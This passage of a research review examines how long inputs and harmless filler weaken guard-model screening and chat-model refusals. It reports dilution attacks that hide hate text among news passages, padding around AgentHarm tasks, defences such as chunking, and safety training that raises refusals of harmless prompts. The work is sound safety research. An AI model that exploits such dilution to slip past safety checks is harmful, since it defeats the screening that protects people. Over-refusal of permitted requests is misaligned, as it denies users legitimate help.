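If harmless text hides harmful text from a guard model, the operator can split the input and screen each piece. Chu and colleagues tested this with the 94 full-length hate texts, each mixed with three harmless news passages of 250 to 350 words. They screened each input whole, then in chunks of up to 300 words, and measured how often nine chat models still produced a harmful translation.

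The table gives the harmful response rates for Qwen3, which were the highest or tied for highest of the nine models in every column. Because Qwen3 translated nearly everything that reached it, its rates also approximate how often each guard model failed.

| Guard model | Harmful text alone | Mixed text, screened whole | Mixed text, screened in chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.053 | 0.936 | 0.340 |
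| Llama Guard 2 | 0.000 | 0.979 | 0.170 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.000 | 0.787 | 0.032 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.000 | 0.053 | 0.011 |

With chunks, 32 harmful translations remained on Qwen3 with Llama Guard, 16 with Llama Guard 2, three with Llama Guard 3 and one with the Moderation API. Chunking helped with every guard model, but an operator using the first Llama Guard would still have missed about a third of the texts.

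The Moderation API had an advantage in this comparison because Chu and colleagues had used it to select the harmful texts. The chunk size also suited the test, because the harmful text followed a news passage of about 300 words, so most of it usually fell within the second chunk. In an ordinary document, a chunk boundary could split a harmful passage, or a chunk could contain one harmful sentence and 280 harmless words.

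The researchers tested chunking only on inputs that contained harmful text, so their results don't reveal how many harmless documents it would block. This matters because every extra chunk is another opportunity for a false alarm. If a guard model wrongly flags a proportion q of harmless chunks, and its errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in N chunks is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

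With q at 1%, a document of 128 chunks would have a 72% chance of being blocked. Real errors are not independent, but Chen and colleagues found the same tendency. When they split 32,768-word inputs into 256-word chunks, the guard models wrongly flagged 45.40% of the safe inputs, compared with 14.22% of safe 256-word inputs. With 64-word chunks, they wrongly flagged 75.45%. The researchers had removed Wikipedia passages that triggered guard models, so ordinary harmless text could cause even more false alarms.

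### Choosing when to split the input

Chen and colleagues try to limit this cost by splitting only some inputs. Their method requires no further training of the guard model and works as follows:

1. The guard model screens the whole input. If it labels the input unsafe, that verdict is final.
2. If it labels the input safe, the software checks the input's length and whether it is a user's prompt or a chat model's response. It then looks up the best setting for that combination in a table that the researchers prepared from test data.
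3. The setting either accepts the safe verdict or splits the input into chunks of 64, 128, 256 or 512 words, and the guard model screens each one.
4. If any chunk is unsafe, the software labels the whole input unsafe.

They also offer an alternative to chunking for the third step, which they call attention-head sharpening. A guard model has many attention heads, components that each weigh earlier tokens differently. The researchers found that a small proportion of these heads put much more weight on the unsafe sample than on the filler. Sharpening increases the differences between the weights in those heads. A typical setting squares the ratio between two weights, so a token with three times the weight of another ends up with nine times the weight. This works only with open-weight guard models because the operator has to change the model's internal calculations.

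The table compares the methods' scores on the researchers' own benchmark, averaged over six guard models. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here for unsafe inputs.

| Method | F1 | Safe inputs wrongly flagged | Tokens processed at 32,768 words, relative to one ordinary check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 64.86 | 16.92% | 1.00 |
| With selective chunking | 82.03 | 29.40% | 2.94 |
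| With selective sharpening | 76.41 | 21.94% | 1.76 |

Across five test sets, including two of long inputs designed to get around safety measures, chunking raised the average score by 21.79 points and sharpening by 12.56. The researchers built the lookup table from only part of their own benchmark, so the gains on the other four sets suggest the method works beyond the data used to tune it.

The effect of chunking varied widely across models. It added 40.01 points on NemotronGuardV3 but only 1.75 on Qwen3Guard, and it slightly lowered PolyGuard's score. The last two already handled long inputs fairly well, so they had less to gain. The lookup table contributed little. A single fixed chunking setting raised the average from 61.77 to 82.16, and the complete method reached 83.56. An operator could therefore get most of the benefit from ordinary chunking, but with more false alarms.

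### Why guard results need not apply to refusals

A guard model only labels text, whereas a chat model must also either carry out the user's task or refuse it. Because chat models are trained to be helpful, one may translate text even when it detects that the text is harmful.

In the experiments by Chu and colleagues, the guard model was sometimes stricter than the translating model and sometimes more lenient. GPT-3.5 Turbo translated all 94 hate texts when given them on their own, while Llama Guard 2 flagged every one. On the mixed inputs, Llama Guard 2 missed at least 92 of the 94, since that many led to harmful translations by Qwen3. Llama 2 produced harmful translations of only eight, so the guard model's errors were a poor predictor of its behaviour. At least 84 inputs that passed the guard model led to no harmful translation by Llama 2, although some of its responses may have been confused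 or incomplete rather than refusals.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also supports the distinction. The study examined the internal states of the chat models Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 as they processed short requests. At the end of the user's instruction, the internal states for harmful requests that the models accepted mostly resembled those for harmful requests that they refused. The models apparently represented requests as harmful even when they accepted them.

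Zhao and colleagues then gave the models harmless requests, each followed by a question about whether the request could cause harm, and changed the models' internal states directly. The models tended to answer yes when the researchers shifted the internal state in the direction associated with harmfulness, but still tended to answer no when they shifted it in the direction associated with refusal. They conclude that a model's judgment of harm and its decision to refuse are partly separate, though they did not test this on long inputs.

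Harmless text could reduce refusals in two ways. It could make the harmful passage harder to recognise, as the detection results for Llama 3 suggest, or the model could still recognise the passage but be less likely to refuse. To find out which, researchers could ask a chat model whether a mixed document contains harmful text, separately ask it to translate the document, and compare the responses at each proportion of harmful text. Chu and colleagues ran their safety check only on undiluted texts, where the models' verdicts nearly always matched their actions.

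## Experiments that add padding around a request

Padding doesn't change the request, so a model should respond the same way at every length. Hadeliya and colleagues tested this with up to 200,000 tokens of padding. Of the four models they used, only DeepSeek-V3.1 has open weights. It refused slightly less often as the padding grew to 50,000 tokens and more often near its context limit, while its ability to do harmless tasks declined only a little.

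### Harmful tasks that require tools

The tasks come from AgentHarm, a benchmark of 44 harmful tasks in eight categories, including fraud and disinformation. To complete one, a model has to call several tools in order, such as a search engine and then a social media account. The tools are simulated, so the model's actions have no effect outside the test. The researchers also gave the models harmless tasks, which show whether a model can still use the tools.

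AgentHarm offers four versions of each task. Hadeliya and colleagues used the easiest, which spells out the steps and names the first tool. All four models could complete tasks at this level without padding, so task difficulty is unlikely to be the cause when they fail with padding.

For random padding, the researchers drew tokens from the vocabulary of an OpenAI tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and gave every model the same sequence. The fiction padding covered five genres, and the related-text padding included textbooks and encyclopedia articles. When the padding described other tasks (multi-task padding), the researchers told the model to ignore them. They ran each setting at least three times.

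The table gives the results for random padding placed after the task.

| Model | Documented window (tokens) | Refusal rate on harmful tasks | Score on harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128K | Slight fall up to 50K, then a jump near the limit | Rise up to 50K, then back to about the starting level | Down 10 points at a reported 200K |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1M | From about 5% to nearly 40% at 200K | Down to about a third at 200K | From 80% to 40% at 200K |
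| Grok 4 Fast | 2M | From about 80% to either 10% or 40% at 200K | Severe drop between 50K and 100K | Zero at 200K |
| GPT-5 | 400K | Very high at every length, up to 150K | Low from the start, with a slight fall | Stable up to 10K, not tested beyond |

### DeepSeek-V3.1 below and near its limit

DeepSeek-V3.1 is the most informative of the four models. It kept most of its ability, so changes in its score on harmful tasks probably reflect changes in how often it refused. Hadeliya and colleagues attribute the higher scores up to 50,000 tokens to fewer refusals. Near the limit, refusals became more common and the score returned to about where it had started.

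These changes may involve very few tasks. With 44 tasks, each refusal changes the rate by 2.3 points, and a rate of 15% corresponds to six or seven refusals. Rerunning the same tasks shows how much a model's responses vary by chance, but not whether other harmful tasks would give the same result. The researchers also break the results down by category, with an average of five or six tasks in each. In this breakdown, they describe DeepSeek-V3.1's refusal rates as fairly stable, mostly between 10% and 20% at every length, and zero for disinformation and copyright. That is hard to reconcile with a large jump near the limit.

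The researchers list a 128,000-token window for DeepSeek-V3.1 but report results with 200,000 tokens of padding in the longest run. This seems to conflict with their appendix, where they write that padding stops at a model's maximum window if that is below 200,000 tokens. They also write that they converted the random padding with DeepSeek's own tokenizer and adjusted the plots, but neither statement explains how the input fitted in the window.

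The 200,000 figure might be the length before conversion, but the padding would then have had to shrink by at least 36%. The provider's software might also have deleted part of the input, though presumably not the task itself, since the score on harmless tasks fell by only 10 points. Because of this discrepancy, readers can't tell how full the model's window was in the longest run.

### Telling refusals from lost ability

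As padding grows, GPT-4.1-nano refuses more often and completes much less of each harmful task. Its score on harmless tasks also halves, so much of the apparent gain in safety must come from lost ability.

A rough calculation separates the two effects. If r is the refusal rate, s the average score on tasks that the model does not refuse and p the average partial credit on tasks that it does, the overall harm score is

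H = (1 − r)s + rp.

Suppose refused tasks score zero (p = 0). If the score on attempted tasks, s, had stayed the same, the rise in refusals from 5% to 40% would have reduced the harm score, H, to 0.60/0.95, or 63%, of its starting value. H actually fell to about a third, so s must have dropped to roughly 53% of its earlier level, which is close to the halving on harmless tasks. Lost ability therefore reduced H slightly more than refusals did.

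GPT-4.1-nano refused less often at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000, but its scores fell further. At the longer length, it did about equally badly on harmful and harmless tasks.

The published refusal rates for Grok 4 Fast conflict. Hadeliya and colleagues write in the abstract that the rate fell from about 80% to about 10% at 200,000 tokens of padding, but in the results they write that it halved, which would be about 40%. In either case, the model had stopped refusing many harmful tasks but could no longer complete even the harmless ones. The refusal rate alone would suggest that long inputs had made the model more dangerous, even though its harm score fell.

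The researchers also doubt that every refusal came from safety training, because some models refused much more often once the padding reached a certain length. A model might refuse because it is confused, and it may even refuse harmless tasks.

Models sometimes refused only after they had begun to act. These delayed refusals were a small share of the total, but the share grew with longer inputs, especially for Grok 4 Fast. A refused task can earn partial credit because the model may already have carried out part of it, for example by searching for material before declining to post it. The calculation for GPT-4.1-nano is therefore only approximate.

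### The type and position of the padding

On harmful tasks, GPT-4.1-nano scored highest when the padding was unrelated fiction, followed by related articles, random tokens and descriptions of other tasks. All four kinds of padding were equally long, so length can't explain the differences. Grok 4 Fast's scores didn't follow this order. It refused so often that its scores stayed close to those without padding, until they collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens with every kind of padding.

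The multi-task result is hard to interpret because some of the added tasks were harmful, so a model might refuse because of the padding instead of the actual task. The related articles pose a milder risk of this kind, since an encyclopedia article about fraud may make a fraudulent request easier to recognise. Unrelated fiction is the best of the four kinds of padding for testing length, because it reads like ordinary text and has no connection to the task.

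Both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast lost ability more slowly when the random padding came before the task. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest this is because training rarely requires models to connect widely separated text. The comparison covered two closed models' scores on harmful tasks, so it doesn't establish whether placement changes refusals in open-weight models.

Other work also suggests that filler can affect safety whatever its meaning. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that even meaningless filler was associated with more harmful compliance at lengths of up to 128,000 tokens. The kind of token can matter even in short inputs. *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025) found weaker refusals when a software error exposed a model to special tokens that it should ignore.

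### Explicit requests in six open-weight models

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) included a control that presented 100 harmful requests in full, either without a long context or within one of 16,000 or 64,000 tokens. Five of the six open-weight models (GPT-oss-20b, GPT-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B, MiniMax-M2 and Kimi K2 Thinking) gave safe responses to between 98% and 100% of the requests at every length.

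The exception was DeepSeek-V3.2, whose rate of safe responses fell from 100% without the long context to 96% and then 92%. At 64,000 tokens, eight of the 100 responses had changed, all from safe to unsafe. If length had no effect, an exact sign test gives a 0.8% probability of a split that uneven, and the chance that at least one of six models would show such a result is about 5%. The evidence is therefore suggestive, and it fits the slight fall in refusals that Hadeliya and colleagues saw in DeepSeek-V3.1 at similar lengths. Gemini 3 Flash, a closed model, changed far more, from 100% to 72% and then 55%.

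Fu and colleagues counted a response as unsafe only when an automated judge gave it the highest score for fulfilling the request. Incomplete or confused answers therefore counted as safe, so these rates are not refusal rates. The test stopped at 64,000 tokens and doesn't show what the models would do close to their limits. In the study's main experiments, models refused much less reliably when they had to infer a harmful aim, although more reasoning helped.

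### Separating length from retrieval

Padding can harm performance because the model fails to find the relevant text among the filler, or it might find the text but use it less well. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the second possibility in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, using two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

One experiment used short problems in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and simple addition. The facts came first and the question last, with up to 30,000 tokens of essays between them. In a separate run, the model had to copy out the facts and the question, and any difference from the original counted as a failure. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama copied 97% of the problems exactly both with and without 30,000 tokens of filler, but the filler reduced its accuracy on the same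 problems from 63.2% to 39.0%.

The essays might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank space. They also moved the blank space in front of the facts, which kept the facts next to the question. Finally, they masked the filler, so the model could not use those tokens but still treated the facts and the question as far apart. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost with 30,000 tokens of filler.

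| Filler | Llama 3.1 8B, average of four tests | Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | Mistral 7B, average of four tests | Mistral 7B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays between facts and question | 42.3 | 24.2 | 38.8 | 20.3 |
| Blank space between them | 26.7 | 20.2 | 20.8 | 14.0 |
| Blank space before both | 16.2 | 19.4 | 11.2 | 10.1 |
| Masked filler between them | 35.2 | 21.1 | 17.2 | 11.8 |

Keeping the facts next to the question reduced the average loss from blank space by 39% for Llama and 46% for Mistral. Distance therefore matters, as the placement test with harmful tasks also suggests, but it does not explain the whole loss. Closeness to the context limit does not fully explain it either, because Llama still lost many points with 30,000 tokens of filler, which take up less than a quarter of its 128K window but nearly all of Mistral's 32K window.

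Du and colleagues conclude that length by itself reduces performance. Liu (2026) disputes that reading of the masked results in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*. Masking leaves large gaps between the positions of the tokens the model can see. Models don't encounter such gaps in training, so the gaps, rather than the length, could cause the loss in performance.

Liu asked small open models to find a four-digit code stated once in a long input. With 32,000 tokens of visible neutral filler, such as random words or numbers, Qwen2.5 1.5B gave the right code 96% to 99% of the time. When Liu masked the same filler so the model could not see it, accuracy fell to between 48% and 54%. Masking is therefore a poor way to measure the effect of length on this task.

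Filler that resembled the answer reduced accuracy far more. Liu replaced the neutral text with statements in the same form as the one containing the code, and some of these gave a different code for the same item. Accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at lengths of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. The contradictory statements caused most of the loss, and even one reduced accuracy sharply.

Blank space can also lower accuracy. On MMLU, Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral text, 53.9% when Liu masked that text, and 36.0% with blank space of the same length. Du and colleagues had chosen blank space and masking to minimise distraction, but in this comparison both lowered accuracy more than unmasked neutral text did.

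Liu's result leaves open whether length alone impairs reasoning, even if it hardly affects the search for a single fact. The retrieval experiments used one artificial task and models of at most 3 billion parameters. On MMLU, Liu reproduced the loss with masked padding, which was 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens on two other models, but did not test visible neutral text beyond 4,096 tokens.

Liu's work mainly gives researchers a reason to choose padding carefully in refusal tests. Padding that described other tasks lowered GPT-4.1-nano's scores the most. Such descriptions compete with the user's request, much as the contradictory codes compete with the correct one, so a researcher who used only that kind of padding could easily mistake competition for an effect of length.

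### Instructions and reasoning in padded inputs

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) compares the effects of content and length on whether models keep following formatting rules, such as a ban on bullet points. When Gamage added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in total, to a long conversation about a software fault, the models broke the rules more often. A control used descriptions with a similar structure but only neutral monitoring terms.

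In the two models tested with neutral descriptions as a control, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the content of the cloud tools accounted for 62% to 100% of the effect, so length could explain at most 38%. The neutral descriptions were longer than the cloud tool descriptions, at 620 tokens each against 482. This somewhat strengthens the finding, because the longer text had a smaller effect.

Gamage argues that a ban on bullet points resembles a ban on disclosing passwords, because both forbid something the model would otherwise write. But a formatting rule appears only in the prompt, where padding can push it further away. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and this trained behaviour has no single place in the input. Refusals might therefore withstand padding better than these rules do, although the experiment did not test this.

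Recent open-weight models also reason less when padding precedes a problem. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put a long passage of Shakespeare before 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems and left the problems unchanged.

| Model | Accuracy without padding | Accuracy with padding | Change in reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | −43% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | −32% |
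| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | −51% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | −21% |

The models mostly cut the checks they normally make after reaching a first answer. To confirm that the padding caused this, Rodionov and colleagues had Qwen3-32B continue the same pieces of its own unfinished reasoning with different amounts of padding in the prompt. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases without padding, 26% with 128 tokens of padding and 46% with 16,000.

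This could matter for safety if a model uses its reasoning to decide whether a request is acceptable. A model that stops checking its mathematics might also stop checking for harm, but nobody can infer that from mathematics scores, and a refusal may need only a few words of reasoning. Researchers could test for a link by measuring both refusals and reasoning length on the same padded requests.

Du and colleagues tested a possible remedy by having Mistral copy out the relevant parts of a long input and then solve the problem from the copy alone. With 26,250 tokens of essays in the original input, accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. An operator could similarly have a model extract the user's request and judge it in a short, separate prompt. This would help only if the model extracted the request correctly. As with splitting a document into chunks, a request may also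 look harmless without the text around it.

### Using padding and repetition together

With padding, researchers can compare different types and positions of filler at a fixed length, and they can put the same filler around a harmless task to measure how much ability the model loses. Experiments that repeat a passage can't vary the filler, because the added text is always another copy of the passage.

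Repeating a harmful passage rules out dilution and distance better than adding padding does, because the harmful share of the input stays the same and some harmful text is always close to the start of the model's response. Dilution and distance therefore cannot explain the rise in harmful translations by Llama 3 when Chu and colleagues repeated a passage.

Applying both methods to the same model, harmful passage and task could narrow down the cause. For example, researchers could ask the model to translate the passage and lengthen the input with either extra copies to translate or neutral text to leave alone.

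| Refusals with padding | Refusals with repetition | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fall | Fall | Length itself |
| Fall | No change | Dilution or distance |
| No change | Fall | The number of copies |
| No change | No change | No effect at the lengths tested |

A fall under both methods could still have two separate causes, so the study would also need harmless controls and several kinds of padding. The existing results can't fill in the table for any model, because Chu and colleagues tested none of the models that Hadeliya and colleagues did.

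## Safety benchmarks built from long documents

Tests built from real reports, transcripts and novels are closer to ordinary use than tests that lengthen prompts artificially, because the text stays on one subject and the user's instruction depends on the content. But they give researchers less control. If a benchmark's long documents are mostly crime novels and its short ones are mostly forum posts, a lower rate of safe responses on the long ones could come from the subject, the task or the length.

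### Long documents with risky instructions

*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 1,543 cases, each pairing a long document with an instruction. The cases cover seven categories of safety issue and six types of task, and the documents average 5,424 words. Most models responded safely in fewer than 55% of cases.

That figure comes from deliberately difficult cases. For each document in *LongSafety*, workers wrote three instructions that they expected to cause a safety problem, each for a different type of task, and the researchers kept only the one most likely to do so. A model that fails half of these cases may fail far fewer ordinary requests about long documents.

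The scoring is also strict because a case counts as safe only if the model responds safely in two runs, one with the instruction before the document and one with it after. A model that responds safely 75% of the time in each position could therefore score between 50% and 75%. A short-input test that requires only one safe response will tend to produce higher scores even if length has no effect.

Lu and colleagues report that models that do well on short inputs are not necessarily safe on long ones. Short-prompt tests are therefore not enough for an operator choosing a model for document work. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because a long document also adds new content.

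One test by Lu and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of length. They varied how much of each document the model received, keeping the paragraphs most relevant to the instruction first, and found that longer inputs can make responses less safe. The topic and task stay the same, but the added paragraphs are less and less relevant, so the test combines length with a form of dilution. They also found that relevant context can itself increase the risk, so a document's content matters as well as its length.

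### Training on long safety examples

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) also used the name *LongSafety* for what they describe as the first attempt to train models for safety on long inputs. They built a training set of 17,000 examples, each pairing a long input with a safe response, and a separate benchmark of about 1,000 questions called LongSafetyBench. Inputs in both average about 41,000 tokens. In some, only the question is harmful. For others, the researchers inserted harmful material into a harmless document or used a document that is harmful throughout.

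LongSafetyBench is a multiple-choice test in which most questions offer four answers: one that misunderstands the task, one that misses the relevant information, one that recognises the harm but responds unsafely, and one that is safe. The option letter to which the model gives the highest probability counts as its answer. The safe-response score is therefore not a refusal rate, and a model that picks the safe option might still write something harmful in a free-form answer. The researchers acknowledge this limitation.

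Six open-weight models were each trained for 1,000 steps, with eight examples per step, on inputs of up to 32K tokens. In the two models that were tracked, most of the improvement came within the first 400 steps, or 3,200 examples. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose the safe answer, with the input capped at 32K or 128K tokens.

| Model | 32K, before training | 32K, after | 128K, before training | 128K, after |
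|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.2 | 50.6 | 49.3 | 50.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48.8 | 52.2 | 43.7 | 52.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.4 | 66.5 | 49.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 36.7 | 42.8 | 37.3 | 45.5 |
| InternLM2.5 7B | 40.9 | 47.2 | 40.4 | 46.0 |
| InternLM3 8B | 48.4 | 56.3 | 49.2 | 56.7 |

Every model improved, including at lengths beyond those in training, but only Qwen2.5 7B reached 60%. Huang and colleagues write that all the models improved on every type of harmful input, but in their figures Llama 3.2 3B fell from 52.5% to 43.5% on documents with some harmful material inserted.

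The training seems to have affected the models differently. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B recognised the harm in 63.0% of questions and chose the safe answer in about 69% of those. Training raised recognition to 72.4%, but the share of recognised cases answered safely barely changed, at 70%. Qwen2.5 7B's recognition rose less, from 70.5% to 76.3%, but the share of recognised cases it answered safely rose from 73% to 87%.

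Huang and colleagues tested whether the training examples had to be long by making a short version of their training set, with the same questions and responses but without the long documents. They mixed each version with an equal amount of general long-text training data and compared the results on two models. The short version raised the safe-response score by 7.2 points on Llama 3.1 8B and 7.6 on Qwen2.5 7B, while the long version raised it by 11.3 and 12.2. The short version produced more than three-fifths of the long version's gain on both models, although the researchers emphasise that short safety data cannot replace long data. The remaining difference of four or five points, on about 1,000 questions, is only a little more than chance could produce.

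Training on HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, two widely used sets of short safety examples, changed the scores by −0.6 to +3.2 points. The choice of questions and responses therefore mattered at least as much as the length of the training inputs.

After safety training, average scores on short and long capability tests rose for all six models. A few individual scores fell, the most being a 1.6-point drop for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of difficult long-document questions. These tests don't measure whether the models also began to refuse harmless requests, which is a more likely side effect of safety training than lost ability.

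The untrained models' scores also provide a rough test of the effect of length. Between the 32K and 128K caps, these scores changed by between −5.1 and +6.1 points, with an average change of almost exactly zero. To meet the lower cap, the researchers cut the middle out of longer inputs, which could have removed the harmful passage along with the harmless text. If they raised the cap on the same inputs, many would not have become longer. The scores show no general decline with length, but they are weak evidence that none exists.

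### Harmful aims that a model has to infer

In their main experiment, Fu and colleagues never stated the harmful aim in full, so a model could recognise it only by connecting separate pieces of information. Their control used explicit requests. They tested 15 models on 100 harmful aims, with three kinds of inference for each. The input lengths were the same as in the control, and the added text came from unrelated books. Although the added text is natural prose, the design still resembles padding more than a real document.

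The table gives the percentage of safe responses for the six open-weight models, averaged over the three kinds of inference. As in the control, incomplete answers count as safe, so these figures are upper limits on the refusal rate.

| Model | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | 89.0 | 66.7 | 48.0 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 91.3 | 58.3 | 40.0 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 75.0 | 53.0 | 54.3 |
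| Kimi K2 Thinking | 57.7 | 44.7 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 44.3 | 64.0 | 60.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 35.7 | 21.7 | 26.0 |
| Average | 65.5 | 51.4 | 45.6 |

When the same requests were explicit, the six models averaged 100%, 99% and 98%. With no added text, requiring the models to infer the aim lowered the rate by 34.5 points. Adding 64,000 tokens to explicit requests lowered it by 2 points. The two changes together lowered it by 54.4 points, about 18 more than the sum of their separate effects. Length therefore seems to matter mainly when the harm is already hard to recognise.

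The models behind the average differed widely. The two GPT-oss models became less safe at each step, whereas MiniMax-M2, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2 declined no further in safety after 16,000 tokens. Qwen3-Next gave safe responses more often with the added text than without it. It may have refused more often or failed to work out the aim, and the published rates don't distinguish the two.

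Fu and colleagues tested whether the GPT-oss models could still make the inference as inputs grew longer. They gave both models harmless aims in the same form, and the models worked out between 95% and 100% of these aims at every length. The models could still connect the information at 64,000 tokens, so the lower rates of safe responses did not come from a general decline in ability.

GPT-oss-20b handled explicit harmless requests correctly 95% of the time with no added text but only 75% of the time at 64,000 tokens. Nearly all its responses to explicit harmful requests were safe, but some of these may therefore have been failures to find or follow the request. The accuracy figures are all multiples of 5%, which suggests that the researchers used as few as 20 harmless requests, so the drop could represent only four of them.

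### Evidence on length itself

In the clearest test of the effect of length alone, Fu and colleagues gave three of the open-weight models all 520 requests in AdvBench, the source of their original 100. With no added text, all three responded safely to every explicit request.

| Model | Safe responses at 16,000 tokens | Safe responses at 64,000 tokens | Unsafe responses at 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
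| GPT-oss-20b | 99.2% | 99.2% | 4 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 99.2% | 96.7% | 17 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 95.2% | 96.3% | 19 |

The counts can be calculated from the percentages. Chance is unlikely to explain 17 or 19 changes in one direction and none in the other, though it could explain four. Longer input therefore appears to weaken refusals of explicit requests by three to four percentage points in GPT-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2. The original 100 requests were too few to show this clearly. On 100 requests from HarmBench, another collection, the rate for both GPT-oss models was six points lower at 64,000 tokens than with no added text.

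The added books also reduce the share of harmful text and spread the relevant information further apart. Fu and colleagues removed most of this separation by keeping the pieces of information next to each other as the input grew from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. Safe responses still fell by 13.3 points on GPT-oss-120b and 8.7 on GPT-oss-20b, compared with 18.7 and 9.0 when the pieces were spread through the text. Greater separation therefore explains only a minority of the decline over this range. Dilution of the harmful text could still explain much of the rest, because it occurs in both arrangements.

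The amount of reasoning changes the apparent effect of length too. GPT-oss models let the user choose low, medium or high reasoning effort. These are the rates of safe responses to inferred aims for GPT-oss-120b:

| Reasoning effort | No added text | 64,000 tokens | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 72% | 12% | 60 |
| Medium | 91% | 40% | 51 |
| High | 92% | 63% | 29 |

The written reasoning of GPT-oss-20b suggests why effort matters. At 16,000 tokens, the model carried out the inference without recognising the harm in 72.7% of all responses at low effort and 13.0% at high effort. It gave a warning but complied anyway in another 20.3% of responses at low effort and 10.0% at high effort. Longer inputs may also shorten this reasoning, as padding did in the mathematics tests by Rodionov and colleagues.

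### Remedies and their side effects

Fu and colleagues found that reminding a model to consider harm, which Chu and colleagues tested only on short texts, also helps with long ones. An instruction to consider the potential harm of the combined information before responding raised GPT-oss-20b's rate of safe responses from 68% to 97% across all three lengths. For the hardest kind of inference at 64,000 tokens, the rate rose from 40% to 95%. Refusals of harmless but sensitive questions also rose, from 4.7% to 11.7%.

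The reminder restores most of the lost safety at the longest length tested, even though it doesn't shorten the input or bring the relevant information closer together. An improvement that large is further evidence that recognition is the main problem. The reminder worked less well on GPT-4.1, a closed model, which still responded unsafely in 24% of cases.

Safety training can also make a model refuse many more harmless prompts. Fu and colleagues tested SafePATH and STAR-1, two methods developed after the work of Huang and colleagues for models that reason before they answer, on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open-weight model. When the model had to infer the user's aim, its average rate of safe responses rose from 34.2% to 82.3% with SafePATH and to 55.0% with STAR-1. But on a standard test of excessive caution, refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.6% to 41.2% and 36.4%, respectively. Part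 of the safety gain may therefore come from a general tendency to refuse. Running a similar test on the models that Huang and colleagues trained would show whether long safety examples avoid this side effect.

### Distance from the context limit

None of these benchmarks was designed to test a model close to its context limit. The average document in the benchmark by Lu and colleagues is roughly 7,000 tokens long, assuming about 1.3 tokens per English word. That nearly fills an 8K window but takes up about 5% of a 128K window and less than 1% of a million-token one.

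The longest inputs that Fu and colleagues used fill about half of the documented 128K-token windows of the GPT-oss models and DeepSeek-V3.2. They fill about a third of MiniMax-M2's window of roughly 200,000 tokens, and a quarter of the 256,000-token (approximate) windows of Qwen3-Next and Kimi K2 Thinking. For most of these models, the largest losses on inferred aims came between inputs with no added text and inputs of 16,000 tokens. Even the smallest windows are only an eighth full at 16,000 tokens, so closeness to the limit can't explain those losses. The researchers also reached every open-weight model through a hosted service, which may have applied its own limits or filters.

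LongSafetyBench tests some models closer to their context limits. A 32K input fills a quarter of Llama 3.1 8B's window, and an input at the 128K cap would fill all of it, though the average input is only about a third of that length. Inputs above 32K exceed Qwen2.5 7B's standard window unless the operator rescales the position encoding. Qwen's score before training barely changed, from 51.4% at the 32K cap to 49.6% at 128K. However, a multiple-choice score could hide a breakdown, because one option letter always has the highest probability, even if the model would produce garbled text when answering freely.

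## Why length can change refusals and break output

A longer input that still fits in the context window can change how often a model refuses while its output stays readable. Once the input exceeds the window, the output usually breaks down. These two effects need separate explanations. Experiments on small models trace the breakdown largely to position encoding. The change in refusals has several plausible explanations, and no experiment has yet shown which is correct.

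Some of the explanations are better established than others. An explanation is "shown" if a proof or a controlled experiment establishes it, "supported" if measurements agree with it but could have other causes, and "conjectured" if it is plausible but has not been tested directly.

### How attention spreads out

A model's attention layers give every earlier token a score s and convert the scores into weights with a function called softmax:

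w(t) = exp(s(t)) / Σ exp(s(j)).

The weights add up to one, so every token added to the input takes some weight from the others. Suppose one token, perhaps the word that marks a passage as hateful, scores 5 points above all the others, which score the same. In an input of n tokens, its weight is

e^5 / (e^5 + n − 1).

This gives about 0.60 for n = 100 and 0.04 for n = 4,000. The important token has the same score in both cases, but at n = 4,000 the other 3,999 tokens together get 96% of the weight.

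The size of the loss depends heavily on the gap between the scores:

| Tokens in the input | Weight with a gap of 5 | Gap of 10 | Gap of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 99.6% | Over 99.9% |
| 4,000 | 3.6% | 85% | 99.9% |
| 128,000 | 0.1% | 15% | 96% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 2% | 77% |

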